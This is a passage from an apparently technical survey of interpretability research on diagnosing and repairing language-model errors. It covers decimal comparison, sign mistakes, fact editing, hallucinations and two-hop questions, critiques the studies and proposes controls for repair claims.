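| C favours the second option on every question | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The fault is elsewhere | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The repaired answer is the same in all three cases. In the first, removing C's contribution removes the fault, although C may only have been passing on a mistake from an earlier component. In the second, C contributes to this error but helps whenever the second option is right, so removing it would cause new errors. In the third, C did not contribute to the error, and the researcher has used it to correct the answer while leaving the fault in place.

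### Two explanations for 9.11 and 9.8

Transluce offered one explanation in *Monitor* (2024), which describes a tool for inspecting and adjusting neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The tool automatically flags groups of active neurons that seem unrelated to the question. For 9.8 and 9.11, these included neurons associated with Bible verses and with the September 11 attacks. Both associations could favour the wrong answer, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. Suppressing such neurons lowered the error rate by 21 percentage points, as Sandoval (2025) recounts in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*.

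This is evidence that the neurons contribute to the error, but it doesn't rule out the second row of the table. Neurons that favour the later verse would help the model compare 9.2 with 9.8, where the later verse is also the bigger number. We would need to know whether suppressing them makes the model worse at such pairs.

Sandoval traced the error to the format of the prompt instead. The instruction-tuned version of the same model was wrong every time the question came between the labels "Q:" and "A:", and 95% of the time in its official chat format. It was always right when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

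To find where the formats diverge, Sandoval saved activations from the successful format and copied them into a run with the "Q:" format. Copying the whole output of a layer produced gibberish, such as strings of slashes. Copying only the output of the attention heads in layer 10 of 32 gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs, but the same change in layer 9 or 11 did not.

Sandoval then copied subsets of layer 10's 32 heads and reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads repaired the answer, but no set of seven did, and no set of odd-numbered heads worked. The paper concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers and odd-numbered heads do something incompatible with that.

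There are three reasons to doubt this conclusion. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so a head's number is an arbitrary label, and the architecture gives no reason to expect even and odd heads to differ. Sandoval reports testing every subset of each group 50 times, which would take about 6.6 million runs, or more than 350 per second over the paper's stated total running time of 4 to 5 hours. The paper also reports in one place that no single head worked and in another that every even-numbered head did.

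The repair of the whole layer is more plausible, but its 1,000 successes are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the model always chose its highest-scoring token and so should give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. The test also covered only five pairs of numbers. In the "Q:" format, the model was wrong on two of them, and the repair corrected its answer for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11.

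Even that repair is harder to interpret because Sandoval copied activations by position between prompts of different lengths. The activation for one word could therefore replace the activation for a different word. This mismatch might explain the gibberish, which Sandoval attributes to incompatible representations.

The two accounts would conflict only if each were meant as the whole cause. They could describe different stages of one process, in which the format changes what the attention heads in layer 10 pass on, which in turn changes how strongly later neurons associated with verses and dates favour 9.11. Alternatively, those neurons might favour 9.11 equally in every format, and the successful format might add enough evidence for 9.8 to outweigh them.

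Sandoval did test whether neurons could explain the effect of format. Sandoval selected the eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 whose activity rose most in the failing format, and shifted them towards their values in the successful one. This didn't fix the answer. But these neurons were chosen for their sensitivity to format, not for any association with the Bible, so the failure doesn't count against Transluce's account. A better test would copy the layer 10 attention output again and record how the activity of the verse neurons changes. If they became less active, and holding them at their original values brought the error back, the two accounts would describe parts of the same process.

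### Wrong signs in long calculations

A study with many more errors can test a repair more thoroughly. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating a determinant, a number obtained from a grid of numbers by adding and subtracting products. It wrote a minus where the method required a plus, so it added 120 instead of subtracting it and answered 323 instead of 83.

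They collected 1,528 such errors and 1,725 correct solutions from five models that had calculated determinants and integrated by parts. For each case, they replayed the model's solution up to the token before the sign, then measured the sign's lead, which is the score of the sign the model had written minus the score of the other sign.

To find which layers set the sign, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The same was true of most correct solutions, except for determinants in Gemma. These models therefore usually write signs in the late layers, whether the signs are right or wrong, so the late peak doesn't show where the mistakes come from.

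Agarwal and colleagues next tested whether the models need the components that seem to write the sign.

| What they ablated | Effect on the written sign's lead |
|---|---|
| One candidate attention head (not tested in Qwen) | Fell by at most 0.46 |
| One MLP layer's contribution to the choice of sign | Almost none, except in Llama's last layers |
| Five MLP layers together | Fell by 4.25 and 7.09 on Llama's two tasks and by 2.52 on Qwen's determinants, but hardly changed in Mistral or Phi |
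| The 15 MLP layers that contribute most in Phi | Fell by 1.34, from a typical lead of 17.8 |

In Llama and Qwen, each of the three large effects of removing five layers was larger than the effect of removing any of the 40 random sets of five layers. Several layers seem to write the sign together, so the others can make up for the loss of one, as in the self-repair experiments.

To change the sign, Agarwal and colleagues found a direction d that separates minus from plus. They subtracted part of each chosen MLP layer's output m along that direction:

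m′ = m − α(m · d)d

A dose of α = 1 removes the layer's contribution along d. A dose of α = 3 reverses the contribution and doubles its size, because 1 − 3 = −2. In four of the five models, more signs flipped as the dose increased, so at least some of the flips required reversing the signal rather than removing it. These flips are repairs of the third kind in the opening table, or at least include a push of that kind.

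At the highest dose, this intervention flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama's held-out integrals. Random directions of matching size flipped 1 of 923 signs across the whole experiment, so general disruption can't explain the result. Agarwal and colleagues also applied the intervention to correct solutions, because flipping a wrong sign doesn't show that the direction represents a mistake. The table shows how many signs it flipped in the determinants at the highest dose.

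| Model | Wrong minus | Right minus | Wrong plus | Right plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
| Mistral | 34% | 63% | 55% | 79% |
| Llama | 35% | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen | 28% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi | 3% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

In all four models that responded, the intervention flipped correct minus signs more often than wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents "minus" and contains no information about whether the minus is correct. Mistral is an exception, since the intervention flipped many signs of every kind. Someone who had tested only the errors might have reported a repair, even though the intervention would do more harm than good on a mixture of correct and wrong minus signs.

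Phi's results led Agarwal and colleagues to separate finding a location from being able to steer there. Phi's errors peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 97% of determinants and every integral, the highest rates of the five models. Yet the intervention flipped only about 4% of its wrong minus signs in the held-back cases. They had predicted this before scoring those cases, and it was one of 23 predictions, out of 29, that proved correct.

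The researchers attribute Phi's resistance partly to its large leads and partly to redundancy, since about 15 layers write the sign. Even when they adjusted the dose for each case, only about half of the signs flipped. Their explanation fits the evidence well, but it also suggests that the sign was less well localised in Phi than the paper claims. Knowing that the decision peaks in the last quarter of a 40-layer model only narrows it to ten layers, and the researchers had selected just layers 37 and 39 as the main writers. Their localisation measure shows when the sign becomes fixed, not how many components write it.

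Another of their explanations fits less well. They call layers that always push towards minus "stamps", and layers that strengthen whichever sign the model is already going to write "amplifiers". They suggest that the intervention works better on stamps than on amplifiers. But Llama, their clearest example of an amplifier, had the highest flip rate in the held-back cases, while Qwen, their clearest example of a stamp, responded less than most. Qwen also has a layer that opposes its stamps and pushes for plus when plus is right, so an intervention's success may depend more on the balance between layers than on the type of any one layer.

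It is also unclear whether these interventions would repair a model's final answers. Agarwal and colleagues scored only the next token after replaying the solution. They could check the rest of the calculation in only a few cases because full solutions at high doses often ended without a readable answer.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers trying to change what models know had already found that locating a fact does not reliably show where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, then tried to overwrite each fact by editing one MLP layer at a time.

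Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix W, which means replacing it with W + baᵀ. For an input x, the layer's output then becomes

Wx + (a · x)b

The edit therefore adds the vector b in proportion to how well the input matches a. If a matches the model's representation of Paris, and b raises the score of "Italy", the edited model will tend to output that Paris is in Italy.

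At layer 6, the default place to edit, the correlation between edit success and the tracing results was slightly negative, at −0.13. If the stored location mattered, edits should have worked better in layers where tracing found the fact. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME also worked for many facts that tracing had located outside the layers researchers usually edit.

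The correlation at layer 6 is less striking than it seems, because edits there scored 99% on average, leaving almost no failures to predict. Scores were above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so the last layer's low scores may account for much of the variance explained by the choice of layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when they made the task resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject, but even then the choice of layer mattered far more.

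Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing does show where the model carries information about a fact, but that this is a different question from where an edit can best change the answer. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. A successful edit would then add no evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

Makelov and colleagues offered a mechanism for this. They showed that a rank-one edit is closely related to patching along a single direction, and that it can work by activating a normally dormant pathway through an MLP layer, whether or not the layer stores the fact. As in the third row of the opening table, the edit works by adding a signal, and the original fact may remain intact elsewhere.

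A successful edit can mislead even when similar edits fail at other locations, as Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained probes to tell truthful answers from false ones, selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs towards their average on truthful answers. This made the model's answers more truthful and informative than applying the same procedure to 16 random heads, which they tried with 16 different random sets.

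This evidence for the selected heads is weaker than it seems, because the data that identified the heads also supplied the direction of the edit, so heads with poor probes were likely to get poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, rewarding the model for preferring truthful answers. Editing the selected heads then worked about as well as editing with no restriction on which heads to use, but so did editing many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective as the unrestricted edit, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

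A trained edit can add something new to the model, so its success at a random head doesn't show that the head normally affects truthfulness. Nor does it show that the originally selected heads are unimportant, and those heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. The experiment covered only one behaviour in one small model, but it shows that a random control is fair only if researchers try as hard to find a good repair at the random locations as at the chosen ones.

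### How often attribution explains benchmark failures

All of these studies used errors that were easy to isolate. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. They used attribution, which takes the logit difference between a wrong token and a better one and works backwards through the layers to divide it among the prompt's tokens.

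The first step was to find the token at which each failure began. Four language models proposed the earliest wrong token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. A failure counted as clean only if replacing that token with an alternative led to a correct solution and the model being studied had clearly preferred the wrong token.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Clean failures |
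|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Overall, about a fifth of the failures were clean enough to analyse. In every benchmark except MATH, attribution to the prompt was enough to explain most of these. For example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma despite an instruction not to use commas. Attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, whereas it clearly did in a larger model. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern in all four benchmarks.

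Tan and colleagues traced the contributions through the model's layers, but many failures on MATH remained unexplained. In one, the model calculated 1.0175²⁰ as a number starting with 1.40 instead of 1.41. Knowing which words affected the choice of digit doesn't explain how the calculation went wrong.

These results show that the method can explain at most a small share of failures. Explaining every clean failure in IFEval would still cover only a fifth of the total. The analysis excludes failures that build up over many steps and can't be traced to a single token. A failure also counts as "explained" if two researchers could see a meaningful pattern in it, which is a weaker standard than predicting what an intervention will do.

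Tan and colleagues tested their attributions by masking the tokens that scored highest. Masking about two tokens on average was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token. This supports the claim that the masked tokens affected the choice, but the model may have switched to a different wrong token. Replacing the wrong token, as they did to select the clean failures, also repairs the error without changing any component. It shows where a different token would have led to a correct answer, but not why the model chose the wrong one.

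### Controls for a repair claim

Researchers can strengthen a repair claim by testing the other explanations for it directly.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Apply the same change to similar questions that the model already answers correctly | The component favours one answer in general |
| Try equally well-tuned changes of the same size and type at random components | Many components could have repaired the answer |
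| Copy the component's activity from failed runs into successful ones | The component's normal activity has nothing to do with the error |
| Change the wording, the order of the options and the examples | The repair depends on one particular prompt |

Copying a component's activity from a failed run into a successful one is the most direct test of whether the component carries the fault, because the copied activity occurred during the error. When Sandoval copied layer 10's attention from the failing format into the successful one, the model began to give the wrong answer. This makes it less likely that the original repair merely compensated for a fault elsewhere, though this test has the same problem of mismatched positions.

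When Agarwal and colleagues gave failed calculations the average activity from correct ones, they repaired almost nothing. Giving correct calculations the average activity from failed ones flipped 79 of 107 signs in Mistral at the highest dose, but none of 130 in Llama. The Mistral result is weak evidence that the activity carries a mistake, because steering had already flipped signs of every kind in that model.

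Inducing an error is also less informative when only two answers are likely, since any large enough push away from the right answer produces the expected wrong one. Changing the examples can help. If a component makes the model treat decimals as verse numbers, copying its activity into a successful run should make the model wrong when it compares 9.8 with 9.11 but leave it right when it compares 9.8 with 9.2. A component that favours the second option would make the model wrong in both cases if the question lists 9.8 first.

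## One wrong answer with several possible internal causes

A repair can at best identify the cause of the error it corrects. Researchers usually test hundreds of errors and report an average, which is informative only if those errors have similar causes. We can't determine this from the answers alone. A transformer reduces the hundreds or thousands of numbers in its final residual stream to one token, so a vast number of internal states lead to the same wrong word. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may never have learned the capital, it may have failed to retrieve it, or it may have retrieved both Sydney and Canberra and chosen the wrong one.

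Two faults, A and B, can cause a set of errors in three ways. The causes are mixed if A produces some of the errors and B produces the others. They are joint if each error requires both faults. They are redundant if both faults are present and either alone would cause each error. In this invented example, the right answer leads by 3 points when neither fault is present, and the model answers correctly when the lead is above zero.

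| Type of error | A's effect | B's effect | Lead | After repairing A | After repairing B | After repairing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, first half | −4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Mixed, second half | 0 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Joint | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Redundant | −4 | −4 | −5 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Repairing A corrects half of the mixed errors, all of the joint ones and none of the redundant ones. But a 50% repair rate doesn't prove that the causes are mixed, because a set with equal numbers of joint and redundant errors would also give 50% for A and 50% for B. To tell these sets apart, researchers have to record which errors each repair corrects. The two repairs correct different errors if the causes are mixed, but the same errors if the set is half joint and half redundant.

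### Many heads behind one kind of error

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied an error to which many attention heads contribute. They showed a model a picture and asked a question that assumed something false about the picture, such as the presence of an object that wasn't there. Models often answer as if the assumption were true.

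One study of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters replaced each attention head's activity with its activity on a neutral question about the same picture, then measured the change in the false answer's lead over the right one. Some heads drove the error and others resisted it. On average, the driving effects added up to 1.51 times the resisting effects. They were also less concentrated in a few heads, with the five strongest driving heads accounting for 14% of the total driving effect and the five strongest resisting heads for 27% of the total resisting effect.

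Zeroing the driving heads made the error less common in all five models, and zeroing the resisting heads made it more common. In InternVL3, for example, zeroing the driving heads lowered the error rate on questions about objects from 69% to 43%. Zeroing randomly chosen heads had little effect, though Jiang and colleagues drew these from all layers, while most driving heads are in the middle and later layers.

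These results make it unlikely that one head causes the error in general. But the effects are averages over 256 examples, so they don't show that each error needs many heads. Small effects spread across many heads could mean that dozens of heads jointly cause each error, or that a few heads cause each error and those heads differ between questions.

### Failing to retrieve a fact and failing to select it

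Factual errors are easier to sort, because researchers have a rough account of how models recall facts. On this account, MLP layers first add information about the subject to the residual stream (enrichment), and attention heads in later layers then select the information the question asks for (extraction). In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to determine which step had failed in each of tens of thousands of errors.

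They gave three models about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is". For each error, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP layer at the subject's last token and recorded the best rank the right answer reached in any layer. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens in Llama-2), they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer, and they classed the error as an extraction failure. Otherwise, they classed it as an enrichment failure.

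| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Most of Pythia's errors seem to come from extraction and most of GPT-J's from enrichment, a difference that can't be seen from their accuracies, which are almost the same.

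These shares depend heavily on the 1% cut-off, which is easy to pass because only a token's best rank across all layers counts. A token with random ranks would have a 1% chance of passing in each layer and, if the layers were independent, more than a 25% chance of passing somewhere in a 32-layer model. Layers aren't independent, so the true figure is unknown, but some of the supposed extraction failures may involve facts that the model never retrieved. Conversely, the logit lens may miss an answer that is present in a form only later layers can use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

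They also ran a causal test, which is more independent because they had not used it to sort the errors. They added random noise to the subject's vectors and kept the cases where the noise made the model favour the right answer. They then exchanged single activations between the noisy run and the original one. The largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper attention layers just before the answer for extraction failures.

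This fits the two proposed causes, but it is surprising that noise could correct an enrichment failure, because random noise can't supply a fact that the model failed to retrieve. The noise may instead have weakened the wrong answer, which would mean that the lower MLP layers produced the wrong answer rather than lost the right one.

The two groups also differed in ways that Yu and colleagues could measure without looking at the middle layers. In extraction failures, the subject's input vector was strongly associated with the right answer (1.17) and even more strongly with the wrong one (1.69). In enrichment failures, both associations were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.81. With noise added, the models still gave the wrong answer 86% of the time in enrichment failures, but only 45% of the time in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues add that the models were less certain during enrichment failures,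 but the entropy they report, which rises with uncertainty, was lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76).

The differences in association and robustness suggest that the sorting reflects a real difference among the errors, but they don't show that there are two separate kinds of error. Retrieval may vary continuously, from facts the model barely retrieves to facts it retrieves strongly, and cutting that range at any point would produce two groups with different averages.

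### Not knowing and erring despite knowing

A researcher can also sort errors by asking the model the same question in different ways. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) put each trivia question six times to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as ignorant if it was never right, and they left out questions it got right only some of the time.

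They then asked the known questions again with four kinds of altered prompt. The mildest added an instruction to be factual and precise. Others added a persona, or a story, written with typos, about a student who only needed to pass a test. The harshest included three examples of questions with false answers. The models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. Even the mildest prompt caused errors. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this prompt it answered "Arctic fox".

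Simhi and colleagues next tested whether one intervention would affect the two kinds of error differently. They added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance.

The gap is large, partly because of how the errors were sorted. An error counted as an error despite knowledge only if the model had answered the same question correctly with another prompt, so we should expect changing the prompt again to correct some of these errors. The models' activations provide more independent evidence. A simple classifier could use them to tell apart correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance with about 50% accuracy for the milder prompts and 60% to 70% for the harshest, compared with 33% by chance. The activations therefore differ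 between the groups, but not enough to sort individual errors reliably.

Errors made despite knowledge resemble extraction failures, but the two categories may not contain the same errors. Simhi and colleagues defined errors despite knowledge by what the model could answer with another prompt, while Yu and colleagues defined extraction failures by what they could read from the model's MLP layers on the failed prompt. A model could answer correctly with another prompt but fail to retrieve the fact from an unusual one. That error would count as made despite knowledge, but it would be an enrichment failure rather than an extraction failure.

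The strawberry problem is a clearer example of a failure to use available information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counts the letter "r" in "strawberry" by listing the letters and keeping a running total. The paper reports that as the written count grew longer, the final answer drifted to 6 at a length of 20 and 8 at a length of 30, although every written step was correct. The information must have been available, because the answer followed from text the model had just written.

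### Whether the categories hold in newer models

The distinction between missing and inaccessible facts seems to hold in much larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They relied on answers alone because they couldn't examine the commercial models' weights.

A model counted as having stored a fact if it could either complete the sentence or answer a question when given the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appeared. To count as able to recall the fact, it had to pass four questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction. For example, a direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question might ask which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model attempted each question eight times and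 passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer immediately. Letting the models reason in writing first, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring rules. Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each storage task and each recall question. It would meet the storage criterion, passing at least one of two tasks, 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²), but it would meet the recall criterion, passing all four questions, only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

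The pattern of failures is better evidence that the models had stored facts they failed to recall. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list. If the models lacked the facts, they should also have had trouble recognising the answers.

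These findings support a division between missing and inaccessible facts. They don't show which layers are responsible, and the older account of that may not apply to every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on facts that several kinds of model recalled correctly. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, restoring early MLP layers helped most, as in earlier studies. In Qwen-2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, both with about 1.5 billion parameters, restoring early attention layers had a large effect instead, concentrated in one layer.

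Choe and colleagues got conflicting results when they tested how much the Qwen models need those attention layers. When they prevented the layers from responding to a restored state, the effect of restoring it barely shrank. They concluded that this method hadn't suppressed attention properly, and found a clearer effect when they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers. But the first result could also mean that other layers can do the same work. Zeroing five layers may also disrupt the model as well as remove information.

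Even so, the sorting method used by Yu and colleagues could misclassify errors in a Qwen model. If attention layers supply the fact, the right answer may never appear in the MLP outputs at the subject. The method would then count the error as an enrichment failure, even though the model had retrieved the answer through attention.

### Answering when the model should have declined

For some invented answers, we also need to explain why the model answered at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features that each respond to a particular kind of content. They used it to trace how features affect one another, then tested the resulting explanations by changing those features in the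 original model.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said it couldn't find a record of him. They traced this to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer features during the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

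The same mechanism may explain a natural error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This error has joint causes. If the model had been able to recall one of Karpathy's papers, it could have answered correctly, and if his name hadn't suppressed the "can't answer" features, it would have declined. A researcher who prevented the false answer by changing only the recall or only the suppression could therefore mistake that one for the only cause.

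The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues changed the features by large amounts compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the errors it explains well may not be typical.

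### Two-hop questions

A question that combines two facts gives a model more ways to fail. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Asking about each fact separately narrows down the cause of an error.

| "The performer of Imagine is" | "The spouse of John Lennon is" | Likely reason for failing the combined question |
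|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The model can't recall the first fact |
| Right | Wrong | The model can't recall the second fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model can't recall either fact, so supplying one won't be enough |
| Right | Right | The model fails to combine the facts |

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied failures to combine two facts that the model could recall separately. They started with 82,020 combined questions and tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where it still gave "Yoko Ono" after the shortened prompt "The spouse of Imagine is". They then analysed between 202 and 595 of the remaining failures of this kind for each model.

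To see whether a model had worked out the first fact, researchers copied its activations at the word "Imagine" into another prompt that asked the model to describe what they represented. In 41% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model, it named the right person, so it had identified Lennon but still failed to name his spouse.

Biran and colleagues propose that the model often identifies Lennon too late. If only the early layers can retrieve a certain fact about him, and the model identifies him after those layers have run, it can't retrieve that fact. In Llama 3 8B, Lennon or his equivalent in other prompts became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the person became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

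They tested the explanation more directly with back-patching. They saved one token's activations from a later layer, then reran the question with those activations inserted at an earlier layer, which gave the model another chance to use the layers in between. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

These rates count a failure as corrected if any combination of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations of a later and an earlier layer. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, luck alone would correct 39% of the failures. The real combinations are far from independent, since neighbouring layers have similar activations, and the successes clustered in particular layers, which luck wouldn't explain. But the rates still overstate how many failures a researcher could correct by choosing one combination in advance.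 The 100% score on questions the model had originally answered correctly isn't reassuring either, because it required only one combination to preserve each right answer.

Back-patching also doesn't prove that the failures it corrects happened because the model identified an entity too late. Extra processing might help a model that had identified Lennon in time but represented him weakly.

A model may also have more than one route to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" partly by identifying Texas as an intermediate step. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". But the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. If either route could produce the answer alone, successfully repairing the two-step route wouldn't show that the model normally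 relies on it.

### Errors from a mechanism that usually works

A model can give a wrong answer using the same intact mechanism that produces its right answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested this in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, which had to say whether a price fell between two limits. Alpaca was right 85% of the time, and its activations matched an algorithm that checks separately whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one.

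The researchers then repeated the interchange interventions on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong. At the best location, the model's answer after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction 71% of the time, compared with 86% on all inputs. Locations that scored high on all inputs also tended to score high on the errors, with a correlation of 0.84. The researchers suggested that the model was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.

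The correlation supports this better than the 71% score does. Two other algorithms scored 70% and 72% on all inputs, and the researchers rejected both as inaccurate. A mixture of causes could also produce 71%. On inputs that Alpaca got right, the best score was 88%, and random directions gave about 50%. If 55% of the errors came from the usual mechanism and scored 88%, and the other 45% had an unrelated cause and scored 50%, the average would be 71%.

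### What an average repair rate hides

The same arithmetic applies to repairs. Suppose a model makes 100 factual errors, 60 because it failed to recall the fact and 40 because it recalled the fact but failed to extract it. A patch corrects 10% of the recall failures and 80% of the extraction failures.

| | Corrected | Not corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall failures | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Extraction failures | 32 | 8 | 40 |
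| All errors | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The average repair rate is 38%, far from the rate in either group. A researcher who reported only the average might conclude that the patch has a moderate effect on factual errors, when it nearly always fails on recall failures and usually corrects extraction failures. The average also depends on the mix of questions. With 20 recall failures and 80 extraction failures, the same patch would correct 66% of the errors.

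The result for an individual error is more useful. Before the test, an error has a 40% chance of being an extraction failure. That chance rises to 84% (32/38) if the error is corrected and falls to 13% (8/62) if it is not.

This calculation needs the repair rate in each group, which researchers don't know unless they have already sorted some errors by other means. They can't infer these rates from the average alone, because a patch with a 38% chance of correcting any error, whatever its cause, would give the same average and no information about causes.

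### Sorting errors by cause

Researchers can sort some errors independently by testing the skills that a question requires, as Biran and colleagues did with the two facts. Such tests work well for ruling out ignorance. If a model reliably names Lennon as the performer of "Imagine", a later error can't be due to a complete lack of that fact. But passing a separate test doesn't show that the model used the skill in the combined question. Failing one is also ambiguous because the test's wording may have caused it, just as the prompt's format affected whether a model compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly.

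A second patch can help classify many of the errors that one patch leaves uncertain. Suppose the second patch corrects half of the recall failures in the invented example and none of the extraction failures. If the two patches work independently within each group, the results are as follows.

| Corrected by | Recall failures | Extraction failures | Chance of an extraction failure |
|---|---|---|---|
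| First patch only | 3 | 32 | 91% |
| Second patch only | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| Both, when tried separately | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 27 | 8 | 23% |

The researcher can now classify 65 of the errors with some confidence. The other 35 respond to neither patch alone, so their cause remains uncertain. Some of them could have both faults and need both patches at once, so it is worth trying the patches together before looking for a new cause.

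The groups can sometimes be estimated without sorting the errors. With two patches, there are five unknowns (the share of recall failures and each patch's repair rate in each group) but only three independent frequencies, since the fourth follows from the total. A third patch brings both counts to seven, which is usually enough to solve for all the unknowns. This works only if there are exactly two groups and the patches are independent within each. Patches in neighbouring layers would probably break the second condition by correcting the same errors. The calculation also doesn't identify which group consists of recall failures, and a patch can correct an error without removing its cause.

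Researchers should also be able to use a proposed cause to predict errors they haven't yet seen. If a model hasn't stored where Oasis first played, it should fail on every wording of the question and do no better than chance at choosing the venue from a list. If it only can't retrieve the band from the venue, it should still name the venue when given the band, and pick the band from a list when given the venue. Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results are evidence of this kind.

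Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate correct answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer, using prompts that contained false examples. When they replaced those examples with the story about the student, the classifier still did better than chance, though it was about 5% less accurate than one trained on that story. This suggests that errors under the two prompts have something in common, which could be a shared cause or a general sign of difficulty that accompanies several causes.

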